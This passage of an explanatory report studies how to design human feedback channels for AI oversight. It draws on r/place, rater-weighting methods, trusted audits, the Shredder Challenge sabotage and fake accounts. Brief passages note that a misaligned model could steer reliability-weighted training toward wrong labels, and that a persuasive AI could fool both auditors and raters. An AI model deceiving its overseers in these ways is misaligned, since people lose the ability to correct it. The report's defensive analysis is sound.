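Part of that rise comes from the success rate, which was 13% in the early snapshots and 38% in the later ones. A program that always predicted success would score about 0.23 early and 0.55 late, so the trained program did worse than this blanket guess in the first two days and moderately better afterwards. Keeping 11% of a picture is also a low threshold for success. With a threshold of 71%, the late score fell to 0.33, again below the blanket guess.

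The program had no data on alliances, negotiations or calls for help, which may have decided many outcomes. Some groups also collapsed late after looking healthy for a long time. The Blue Corner gathered a lot of labour early and later lost much of its territory. The Mona Lisa succeeded on a second attempt after the first failed. An operator who can see only the size and activity of groups should probably settle the rules for resolving disputes in advance, because these figures give little warning of which groups will need those rules.

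### Rate limits in practice

The compulsory five-minute wait between pixels limited each account to about 864 pixels in 72 hours. The busiest account in 2017 placed 545, which would have required at least 45 hours of waiting, while the average was 14. Wu and Silva found that activity remained concentrated in a small share of accounts in every edition, so the limit reduced inequality but left much of it in place.

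Vachher and colleagues think the limit is the main reason that large numbers of ordinary users beat small numbers of very active ones, and they suggest using rate limits to make disputes between online communities more democratic. Their argument has merit, but a rate limit applies to accounts, and one person may have several. Sites can make using extra accounts less convenient. In 2022, r/place made unverified accounts wait 20 minutes instead of five, according to The Conversation's *How r/place showcased the best and worst of online spaces*.

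#### The rise of very fast accounts

Wu and Silva looked for automation by picking out accounts that averaged more than one pixel every five minutes. These accounts made 0.3% of placements in 2017 and 17.1% in 2023. For 2022 the published share is 0.002%, but the counts beside it, 274,579 out of 149.6 million, come to 0.18%. Wu and Silva probably printed a fraction as a percentage. Even with the corrected figure, the share jumps sharply between 2022 and 2023.

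This test misses any script that waits the full five minutes, and it could flag a keen person who followed the rules if the required wait was shorter. Know Your Meme gives the 2023 wait as two minutes, while Place Wiki's *r/place 2023* (2023), a page by participants, gives it as five.

The busiest account placed 3,904 pixels in about 125 hours, or one every 1.9 minutes. A script working without a break under a two-minute limit would have placed nearly as many, about 3,750. So the two-minute figure may be right for at least some accounts, and the 17.1% may include some enthusiastic people. But nobody could keep up the top account's pace for five days without software or someone to share the work.

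*Top 3 Takeaways from 2023's r/Place* (Patalita, 2023) describes a picture for a Moroccan school that appeared in less than a minute, and says many Reddit users stayed away because they felt powerless against bots. This is one blogger's reading of online comments, but it points to a danger for oversight. If honest raters leave because their votes seem pointless, the automated share of votes will rise even if nobody adds another bot.

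An operator can avoid some of this confusion by enforcing the limit on the server and recording which limit applied to each account and when. Investigators would then know whether an account had broken the rule or just used its full allowance.

### When the crowd turns on the operator

The 2023 edition opened during a dispute between Reddit and its users. Reddit had begun charging high prices for its API, which lets outside programs read and post on the site, and several popular apps had closed. ZDNET's *Reddit is still a mess* reports that more than 9,000 subreddits protested by going private for 48 hours in June. When Reddit opened the canvas in July, people covered parts of it with obscene messages about Steve Huffman, the chief executive. Reddit removed a drawing of Huffman under a guillotine, but participants wrote another insult in giant white letters during the final hours.

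The canvas can't show what share of Reddit's users agreed, since a determined minority could have written all those messages. The earlier blackout is better evidence that the anger was widespread, though moderators can close a subreddit without asking all its members.

The same thing could happen to a channel for AI feedback. Suppose a company raises the price of its chatbot, and angry subscribers give a thumbs-down to every answer for a week. Their complaint may be fair, but the votes contain almost no information about the answers, so a reward model trained on them would learn from noise. A separate place to complain about the company might help. The company should also check whether sudden shifts in ratings coincide with its own announcements before using the votes for training.

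### What successor canvases changed

Wplace, which opened in July 2025, replaced the blank canvas with a map of the world containing about four trillion pixels. FlowingData's *Paint the world with pixels* (2025) described it as having no battles for space. Even with ten million participants, Wplace would have hundreds of thousands of pixels per person, whereas the original r/place had less than one.

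People fought over space because many wanted the same famous places. ClickOrlando's *Welcome to wplace* (2025) found Washington, D.C., covered in political messages. Wplace's *Community Guidelines* allow territorial disputes, but destroying other people's work with no creative intent can lead to a temporary suspension, and using bots or more than one account can lead to a permanent ban. Moderators step in only when someone clearly breaks a rule. Sentinel Colorado reports that users complain enforcement is slow or absent.

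Extra space can reduce conflict only when people don't need a common result. An AI company could let different communities choose their chatbot's tone, much as Wplace lets each town have its own picture. It could not let each community decide when the chatbot should refuse to help build a weapon, because anyone who wanted that help could use a version that allowed it.

Wplace also changed the rate limit. Users start with a stock of 30 pixels and regain one every 30 seconds, ten times the usual r/place rate. The stock grows as they paint more. Painting also earns points, and users who spend them on a country's flag get back 10% of the pixels they place in that country. These rules reward loyalty and give locals some help defending their area. They also give the most active users more power, which would be a poor choice for an oversight channel meant to give raters an equal say.

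Wu and Silva mention two other designs. *Pixel War: Sub Edition* gives each community its own canvas of 64 by 64 pixels, which may help people see that their contribution matters. Pxls.space adjusts the wait to how busy the site is, and builds planning tools and picture templates into the canvas. The templates seem especially worth copying because they give groups without a programmer the same basic tools as groups that can write their own. Wu and Silva did not test whether any of these changes works.

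### When raters should be able to talk

Most of the detailed pictures on r/place, such as the Mona Lisa that thousands of strangers painted, would have been nearly impossible without communication. Someone had to choose a design and a location, and the others had to know about it. Reddit never ran a version in which people couldn't talk, so nobody knows exactly how much communication added.

The finished canvas is hard to interpret. It shows which groups turned up in sufficient numbers and kept coming back until Reddit closed the event. In 2017, nobody outside the company knew when that would be. This isn't the same as showing what most participants wanted. Suppose 900 people would like a corner to stay green and 100 want it black. If the 900 each place one pixel a day and the 100 each place one every ten minutes, black gets 16 times as many pixels.

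Supporters of open participation can reply that this is partly a strength. People who keep coming back probably care more, and a simple poll gives equal weight to people with no real stake and people whose lives the decision will affect. A blind user of an AI assistant has good reason to argue longer than others about how it describes images. But persistence also depends on free time, time zones, software and whether a streamer has taken an interest. An operator who wants to know how strongly people feel can ask them directly, for example by giving each rater the same number of points to divide among several issues.

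In an oversight channel, the case for letting raters talk to each other depends mainly on whether they are making something or judging it. They should be able to talk when they are drafting rules, collecting examples of bad behaviour or dividing up a search for flaws in a program. Talking reduces duplicated work, and one person's discovery can save everyone else time.

Raters should work separately when the operator plans to pool their verdicts, such as when they choose the better of two answers. Conversation would make their errors more alike, and its benefit is doubtful, since the judges in Carro and colleagues' debate study were no more accurate after discussing the case. If one rater may know something the others don't, the operator can let raters exchange evidence between two rounds of private verdicts. Sharing the evidence itself, such as a failed test, is better than sharing a running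 total of votes.

Many projects need both arrangements. Suppose a hospital wants patients to help write rules for an AI system that answers questions about medicines. Volunteers could discuss the problem openly and produce three drafts, keeping a full history of changes so that nobody could win by making the last edit. The hospital would then ask a random sample of patients, including people who took no part in the drafting, to judge the drafts privately. If the sample rated the volunteers' favourite poorly, the hospital would know that the most active people wanted something different from the rest.

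The operator of a public channel can't stop users from coordinating, because they can always open a chat group somewhere else. But the operator can make organising less rewarding by choosing which items each person rates. Groups on r/place could concentrate their efforts because every member could paint the same spot. If an AI company gives each rater a random selection from thousands of answers, members of a group will rarely see the same one.

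## Weighting raters by reliability and checking a sample

When raters judge items separately, the operator can give some raters' judgments more weight than others'. Equal weights are best only if all raters are equally accurate, and they rarely are. The main difficulty is finding out who is accurate without already knowing the answers.

### How much an accurate rater's vote should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and each is equally likely before anyone votes. A rater with accuracy p then votes for A. The chance of that vote is p if A is correct and 1 − p if B is correct, so the vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p). Independent votes each multiply the odds in this way, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each rater therefore gets the weight:

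w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The operator adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other rule makes fewer errors when raters err independently and the operator knows their accuracies.

For example, one rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two who are right 60% of the time vote for B. The first has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. The other two have weights of ln 1.5 each, or 0.81 in total, so A wins, whereas a majority vote would have picked B. The odds for A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.8. It would take six 60% raters voting for B to outweigh the 90% rater.

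The gain from weighting can be large when accuracies differ a lot. If one 90% rater and four 60% raters judge every item, a majority vote is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%, because the four together cannot outvote the best rater. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer. It would be wise to ask first whether that rater had misread the instructions.

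If one answer is more common to begin with, the operator adds the logarithm of its starting odds. This matters when raters are looking for rare faults. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, "harmful" starts at ln(1/9), or −2.20. One report of harm from a rater who is right 90% of the time adds 2.20, which brings the total to zero and the chance of harm to 50%.

#### When the accuracies are estimates

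The operator has to estimate each p, usually from a few items with known answers. A rater who gets ten out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one reduces the weight to ln 11, or about 2.4. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for very scarce data, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It limits the influence of raters who score well by luck, but makes less use of excellent ones.

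Even with twenty known items, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the right weight could easily be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1.

Shared errors do more harm, because the formula counts the same evidence several times. If five raters with 80% accuracy all copied their answer from one website, the formula gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, when the evidence justifies only 4 to 1.

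### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's errors from the votes alone. Their application was patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available. The method goes back and forth between guessing the answers and guessing who is reliable:

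1. Guess the true answer to every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no".
3. Use these error patterns to recalculate how probable each answer is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Step 3 applies the same reasoning as the log-odds weight. For an item that raters 1, 2 and so on labelled y₁, y₂ and so on:

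P(truth is t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π(t) is how common answer t is overall, and C₁(t, y₁) is how often rater 1 says y₁ when the truth is t. A rater's full error pattern is more informative than a single accuracy figure. For example, a strict rater might flag a third of the harmless answers but never miss a harmful one, so their "harmless" label is close to proof but their "harmful" label is weak evidence.

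#### A small example

Five raters judge whether six chatbot answers are correct. Anna and Ben judge all six correctly, while Carl, Dina and Emil each get three wrong.

| Item | Truth | Anna | Ben | Carl | Dina | Emil | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
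| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority is wrong only on item 6. We give each rater a single accuracy to keep the sums short. Anna and Ben agree with the majority on five of the six items, so each gets a weight of ln 5, or 1.61. The others agree with it on four, so each gets ln 2, or 0.69. On item 6, "No" now totals 3.22 and "Yes" totals 2.08, so the verdict changes to the correct answer. In the next round, Anna and Ben agree with the new verdicts on all six items, while the others agree on only three and their weight falls to zero.

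This works because Carl, Dina and Emil mostly make different mistakes, so their ratings on the other items show that they are unreliable. Now suppose the answers in items 4 and 6 are wrong but sound very confident, and all three raters accept both but judge every other item correctly.

| | True accuracy | Estimate when errors are scattered | True accuracy | Estimate when errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
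| Anna, Ben | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Carl, Dina, Emil | 50% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The majority is now wrong on items 4 and 6, and the three who share the error agree with it every time. The method therefore rates them as perfect and Anna and Ben as mediocre. It gives more weight to the wrong answers than a plain vote would, and running it for longer doesn't help. Legion's agreement weights had the same weakness. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, identifies the assumption that fails here, which is that raters' responses are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed.

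#### Weighting raters in preference data

Several recent papers apply this idea to the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran Dawid and Skene's method on MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They allowed three labels, one for each answer and one for a tie. The average reliability score was 0.65, and a few annotators scored below 0.4. Most of these low scorers had labelled very little, so a low score often reflected a lack of data rather than carelessness.

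Huang and colleagues then gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. The adjustment is mild, since under their formula a unanimous vote among five equally reliable raters counts about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split. A small Llama model trained this way won 46.6% of the time on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 43.7% for standard training on the same data. For a Qwen model, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though most of their other comparisons with standard training showed gains.

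Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also estimate a reliability for each annotator, but they bring in the opinion of the model they are training. If the annotator's reliability is η and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability p, the odds that the label is correct are:

(p / (1 − p)) × (η / (1 − η))

This method again applies the log-odds rule, with the model as an extra rater. On MultiPref it raised a small Llama model's win rate on another automated benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%. Suppose an annotator with 80% reliability prefers an answer that the model gives only a 10% chance of being better. The odds come to 4 × 1/9, so the method gives the label a 31% chance of being right, and training mostly pushes the model away from the annotator's choice. This is useful if the annotator misclicked, but worrying if they had noticed a real fault in the model. Cao and colleagues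 did not see this failure in their experiments, which began with well-behaved models, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels.

Both methods need a crowd that is mostly reliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison separately, and states that this can work only because most comparisons are reliable.

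### Asking raters what others will say

Sometimes only a minority of a crowd is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find that minority using a single question and no record of anyone's past accuracy. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The operator then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

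Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, give a numerical example. Is Reno, Nevada, east or west of Los Angeles? Suppose 30% of people know that it is west, and they expect only 15% of others to say so. The remaining 70% say east and expect 90% to agree with them, leaving 10% for west. The average prediction for west is:

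0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

In fact 30% said west, far more than predicted, so the rule picks west and is right.

Prelec and colleagues explain why with a biased coin. Suppose people know that 90% would say "yes" if "yes" were true and 60% would say it if it were false, but they don't know which is true. Their predictions of the "yes" share will average between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people said "yes" than predicted, so the answer is "no", even though most people said "yes".

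Across 490 two-choice items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge questions put to Mechanical Turk workers. The rule can correct biases such as the tendency to guess low on art prices because most art is cheap. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the professionals' majority vote placed it there only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

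The method helped less with forecasts. Rutchick and colleagues tested it on American football games with a class of students, and it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among the students who knew most about football, it was slightly ahead, at 60.2% to 59.0%. In the other two studies, on elections and basketball, it beat the majority vote by one to three points when an objective test showed the forecasters were knowledgeable. It did worse than a majority vote among people who only rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics.

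#### Using the rule for AI oversight

The rule could help when a few raters recognise a flaw and know that others will probably miss it, such as a bug that only experienced programmers spot. But somebody in the crowd must have the knowledge, and raters need some idea of what others will think. The rule can't help if an AI system's answer fools everyone.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than raters predicted, is also easy to manipulate. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call an answer safe and the average prediction for "safe" is 45%, so "unsafe" wins. If 20 raters change their prediction from 45% to zero, the average falls to 36% and "safe" wins, without anyone changing a vote. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a formula that rewards honest predictions. This should work better on paid raters than on people who care mainly about the verdict.

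The rule may not be worth using for panels of AI judges. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) inferred the predictions from correlations between the models' answers, and proved that the correct answer's expected lead under the rule is then no larger than under a majority vote. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people. But the models in Kohli's panel often made the same mistakes, so language models may have more of this bias than the paper suggests.

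### When most raters may be unreliable

A large group that coordinates its votes can defeat any of these methods. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that an operator who personally judges a small number of items can still get good results, even if fewer than half of the raters are reliable.

In this model, many raters each score the quality of a random selection of items from 0 to 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning they roughly agree with the operator about which items are better and make independent errors. The rest can do anything, including collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The operator wants to find the best items, such as the best tenth of a set of training examples.

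#### Why a few checks break the tie

Suppose 30% of raters are honest, 30% are saboteurs and 40% answer at random. The saboteurs agree on a false ranking but otherwise behave like the honest raters, including how often they make mistakes. The ratings then contain two equally large and equally consistent blocs with opposite views of which items are good. No calculation on the ratings alone can identify the honest bloc, because the data would look the same if the two blocs swapped roles.

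Only the operator's own judgements give evidence about which bloc is honest. If the operator is right 80% of the time on items the blocs disagree about, each check multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the bloc the operator sides with. After ten checks, the operator would typically have sided with the honest bloc eight times and the other twice, which makes the odds 4⁶, or about 4,000, to 1 in favour of the honest bloc.

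Only a few blocs need testing, because if a fraction α of raters is honest, at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the honest one. When α is 0.3, the limit is three groups, including the honest one, so even a thousand saboteurs could form only one or perhaps two convincing blocs.

Blocs are hard to find because two raters chosen at random will probably have no items in common. The algorithm uses the whole table of ratings at once to fill in a list of top items for each rater, under a constraint that favours giving many raters similar lists. It then scores the lists against the operator's checks and combines the best-scoring ones. Every list has the same maximum length, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half the items.

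#### How much work it takes

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee needs:

ratings per rater ≈ 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the operator ≈ 1 / (β ε²)

- α is the fraction of raters who are reliable.
- β is the fraction of items the operator wants to select, so 0.1 means the best tenth.
- ε is how far the average quality of the selected items may fall below that of the truly best ones.

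| Change | Work for each rater | Work for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many reliable raters (α) | 8 times | Almost unchanged |
| Select half as many items (β) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Halve the permitted loss of quality (ε) | 16 times | 4 times |
| Double both the raters and the items | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the first row, halving α divides α³ by eight, which multiplies the load by eight. The last row is the most encouraging for oversight because the operator's work doesn't grow with the size of the crowd or the dataset. If the number of items doubles and nothing else changes, each rater's load also doubles.

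The workload for raters is much less practical. With α at 0.4, β at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, the formulas give 50 ratings for the operator and about 20,000 for each rater. These are not forecasts, because the formulas leave out constants, but a workload anywhere near 20,000 ratings per person would be impractical. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the operator's figure is close to the best possible. They think the raters' figure is probably not, and the improved formula they hope for would give about 60 in this example. The theorem is better read as proof that a small, honest check can produce good results from a mostly dishonest crowd than as a procedure ready for use.

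### Designing a trusted audit

A *trusted audit* is a small set of items that the operator or an expert checks directly to calibrate the crowd. The operator can use it to estimate the accuracies for log-odds weights, detect the failure in the second version of Anna and Ben's example, and choose between rival blocs. In Steinhardt and colleagues' procedure, the operator judges items only after the raters have finished, so dishonest raters can't adapt to the audit. Reusing questions with known answers is a weaker check because colluding raters can share the answers.

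An audit needs a random sample of the items raters agreed on as well as the ones they disputed, because the agreed items can contain most of the errors. Suppose a crowd has judged 10,000 answers, agreeing on 9,000 and splitting on 1,000. An expert checks 100 from each group and finds 5 wrong verdicts among the agreed items and 30 among the disputed ones. At those rates, there are about 450 errors among all the agreed items and 300 among the disputed ones.

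Small audits provide little evidence about rare dangers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any. An audit of 100 items that finds no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

#### Items that nobody can check

The biggest limitation of audits for AI oversight is that they need items whose answers someone can establish. An expert can test a program thoroughly or look up a drug dose. There may be nobody who can check whether a long research plan is sound, and people most need help with items like that. The operator can audit the checkable items and assume that raters who do well on those also do well on the rest, but a rater who is 90% accurate on short programs may be guessing on long ones.

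The theorem has the same limitation, though less obviously. In the theorem, a reliable rater is one who agrees with the operator. If a persuasive AI system has fooled the operator and some raters in the same way, the audit will give those raters the most weight.

Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same calibrated scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to invented users with mental health problems. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.4 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. It was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where an operator would most want a firm answer.

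In interviews, each psychiatrist attributed their ratings to a consistent approach to treatment. One prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third culture. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is. But an operator who had hired only one of them would have calibrated the crowd to that person's approach and mistaken agreement with it for accuracy. At least two experts should judge each audit item separately, and the operator shouldn't use an item to score raters if the experts still disagree after comparing their reasons.

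### Mistakes and honest disagreement

The psychiatrists' disagreement suggests a general objection to weighting raters. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one true answer, so it treats anyone who gives a different one as mistaken, even on questions of taste or values.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. The groups held opposite views on some items, and some raters answered carelessly. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods got worse at recovering the minority's views but stayed accurate for the majority's.

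Their own method estimates a separate answer for each group, along with how often each rater is careless. It recovered most of both groups' views, and its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for the closest older method. However, it needs to know which group each rater belongs to, and it assumes that everyone in a group would agree if they paid attention, when real groups are far less uniform.

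Real labels suggest that much disagreement between annotators isn't due to carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, along with the words they had highlighted to justify their choice. Most pairs who disagreed on the label had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had evidently read the post but had different thresholds for calling it hateful or offensive. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the data can't show whether culture or individual taste explains the difference.

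Supporters of weighting can reasonably point out that Huang and colleagues describe their inferred answer as a summary of conflicting views, not as the one correct answer. Their method also labelled 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple pooling. But they then dropped the ties from training, so the model learns nothing from those comparisons, including that people disagree about them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that how a developer combines valid but differing preferences determines which of them the trained system can reflect.

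#### Answers with no preference behind them

Raters can disagree without making mistakes or holding different values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer because the form requires it. They may have no view, or make one up on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Removing the most inconsistent annotators is a routine cleaning step, but when Ghafouri and colleagues did this to existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, because the inconsistent annotators may also have had different values.

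One recommended check is to ask some questions again later, in different words or with the options in a different order. A rater who keeps changing sides probably has no firm view, while one who holds the same unpopular position every time deserves consideration. This check can't detect when raters interpret the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently, and the operator needs to rewrite the question.

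#### Keeping two kinds of score apart

Reliability scores can do the most harm when they carry over from one kind of question to another. Suppose a fifth of the raters on a moderation project find certain jokes demeaning and say so every time. If the operator uses all the labels to estimate a single score for each rater, these raters will look inaccurate, and their votes will also count for less on factual questions, such as whether a post gives the wrong date for an election.

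The operator can avoid this by scoring accuracy only on questions whose answers experts have established, and applying those weights only to similar questions. On questions of value, the operator need only screen out people who answer at random and give everyone else an equal vote. The operator should record how the votes split as well as which answer won. If the channel must still produce one verdict, the operator can use a bridging rule, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, instead of treating the minority as wrong.

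## Protecting the channel from sabotage, duplicate accounts and automated answers

Reliability weights and trusted audits limit how much a bad vote counts. They help much less when one participant can wreck work that others have finished, open new accounts faster than the operator can assess them, or leave the judging to a chatbot. The sabotage of the San Diego team's entry in the 2011 Shredder Challenge is unusually well documented because the team recorded every move.

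### An open puzzle board

Anyone who signed up could move any scrap on the team's board. Federal News Network reported that if the team won the prize, participants would get a dollar of it for each scrap they placed correctly, their recruiter would get 50 cents, and the recruiter's own recruiter would get 25 cents.

The team had joined two weeks late, but its volunteers solved the first three of the five puzzles in four days, which lifted the team to second place on the public scoreboard.

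Most participants did very little. Only 2,106 of about 3,500 ever moved a piece, and in each puzzle at most 10% of users made half of the progress. The third puzzle attracted about twice as many users as the second, but the number who matched any scraps correctly was about the same. Letting anyone join seems to have been useful mainly for finding a few talented people.

The crowd coped well with honest mistakes. In the third puzzle, when somebody separated two scraps that belonged together, users rejoined them within two minutes in 79% of cases and within an hour in 94%. Many of these repairs took only seconds, so some were probably one person picking up a scrap and putting it back.

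### The attacker's advantage

The attacks began about two days into the fourth puzzle. UC San Diego dates the first to the night of November 20, just after the team had appeared near the top of the scoreboard. The attacker first scattered the scraps that people had assembled. When other users began to put them back, the attacker piled scraps on top of one another, so users had to unstack them before looking for matches.

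| | Building the fourth puzzle | Destroying that work |
|---|---|---|
| People | 342 | 1 |
| Moves | 39,299 | 416 |
| Time | 38 hours | 55 minutes |

During those 55 minutes, 18 honest users made 473 moves, more than the attacker did, and still lost nearly everything. Finding a piece's right neighbour takes a long search, but almost any careless move breaks a match.

These figures overstate the effort of repair, because people who have already solved part of a page can probably solve it again faster. A smaller attack gives a better estimate. One attacker spent 133 seconds and 190 moves breaking 88 correct matches. Sixteen users restored 86 of them in 199 seconds, but they needed 628 moves and about eight times the attacker's working time in total.

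Backups reduce this advantage. After the two worst attacks, the team used its log to return the board to an earlier state, so nobody had to rebuild it by hand. But the team took the board offline for 12 hours the first time and eight hours the second. An attacker still has the advantage if one hour's work can stop a crowd for 12 hours.

The team also banned the attacker's accounts and internet addresses, which helped only briefly. Manuel Cebrian, the team's leader, first estimated at least three or four people were responsible. Evidence in the log later suggested two people using eight accounts. They claimed in an email to have recruited a crowd of helpers on the message board 4chan. The log contains no clear sign of such a crowd, though it's still possible that a larger group took part and each person did a little damage.

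### Why the restored board stayed quiet

After the attacks, the crowd took about ten times as long to recover from a setback. In the remaining two weeks it assembled only about 10% of the fourth puzzle, and the team finished sixth. UC San Diego nevertheless counts the fourth puzzle as completed, probably because teams only had to answer questions about each page and could do so from part of it.

Nearly all the earlier users (98%) came back at least once, but they did much less. No new users joined. Cebrian blamed a loss of confidence, saying that people "just panicked".

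The team's own defences may also have been responsible. It introduced a reputation system that restricted what newcomers could do, and limited the final puzzle to people chosen from its top 20 performers. This left newcomers with little to do, which makes it hard to attract recruits. The fourth puzzle was also twice as large as the third, and about three quarters of users had usually dropped out between puzzles even without an attack. These causes can't be separated using the log. Still, an operator should expect both sabotage and the restrictions that follow it to drive people away.

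### Why rivals attack each other

An earlier DARPA contest, the 2009 Network Challenge, also attracted sabotage. Teams raced to find ten red weather balloons around the United States, and a team from MIT won in nine hours with the help of thousands of volunteers. *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014) reports that the MIT team had to spend considerable effort filtering out false reports, some with fabricated photographs of people disguised as DARPA officials.

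A fake balloon sighting takes work to produce and doesn't change the genuine ones, so the MIT team could examine each report separately. The San Diego team had one shared board that anybody could ruin. Most AI feedback consists of separate verdicts, which makes it more like the balloon hunt.

Naroditskiy and colleagues used game theory to work out when rivals in a contest like these would attack each other. In their model, two teams use crowds, and the one with more progress wins the whole prize. An attack costs a fraction q of the prize and sets the other team back by an amount d. A successful attack can change the winner only when the leader is ahead by less than d.

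If the trailing team attacks and the leader does nothing, the trailing team wins. If both attack, the leader keeps its lead and the trailing team has wasted its money. The leader therefore wants to attack only if the trailing team does, and the trailing team wants to attack only if the leader doesn't. Neither can settle on a predictable choice, so each attacks with some probability. Let L be the leader's probability and T the trailing team's. In equilibrium, each team must expect the same payoff from attacking as from holding back:

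Trailing team: (1 − L) − q = 0, so L = 1 − q

Leader: 1 − q = 1 − T, so T = q

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of attacks is one, whatever an attack costs. The trailing team wins if it attacks and the leader doesn't, which has probability q × q. Making attacks more expensive therefore helps the trailing team. It wins 4% of the time if an attack costs 20% of the prize, and 36% of the time if the cost is 60%, because the leader strikes back less often.

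However, when attacks can fail, neither team attacks if the cost of an attack, as a fraction of the prize, is higher than its chance of success.

Limiting the damage works better. An attack can change the winner only if the gap between the teams is smaller than d. If each team's progress is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance of a gap that small is 2d − d², which is 75% when d is 0.5 and 19% when d is 0.1.

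The strange result about costs depends on the leader defending itself by attacking. A company that collects feedback on its chatbot doesn't do that, so a saboteur only has to compare the cost with the likely gain, and a higher cost will deter some people. The advice to limit damage applies more widely. The model also assumes that people attack for the prize, but they may have other motives too. The sender of the San Diego email claimed to be a competitor but also objected to crowdsourcing on principle, calling it "basically cheating".

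### Duplicate accounts

One vote per account is fair only if each person has one account. Suppose 70 people call an answer safe and 30 call it dangerous. Someone with 41 extra accounts can change the result to 71 to 70 for "dangerous". Extra accounts also let one person get around a limit on how often each account may vote, as they could on r/place.

Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks what people pay for fake account verifications on more than 500 sites. The Jerusalem Post reported that the throwaway phone numbers used for these verifications typically cost less than 30 US cents each. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, puts the lowest price at 8 cents. At those prices, the 41 accounts would cost about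 $3 to $12.

Sites have also been slow to remove what such accounts produce. As a test, the research centre NATO StratCom COE (2020) bought 337,768 fake engagements on five social media platforms, and more than 98% of them stayed online.

#### Requiring an account

Requiring even a free account deters honest contributors. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require an account to edit. Bad edits fell sharply, but good edits fell too and made up most of the loss. Members who already had accounts also contributed less, apparently because edits by unregistered visitors, including poor ones, had prompted them to do more.

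Requiring accounts may harm a feedback channel less than a wiki, because a missing vote is easier to replace than a missing article. It would still deter people who notice a single serious fault and want to report it quickly. An operator could accept such reports without an account but have somebody check them before they affect anything, and require an account for votes that count automatically.

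#### Checking names and addresses

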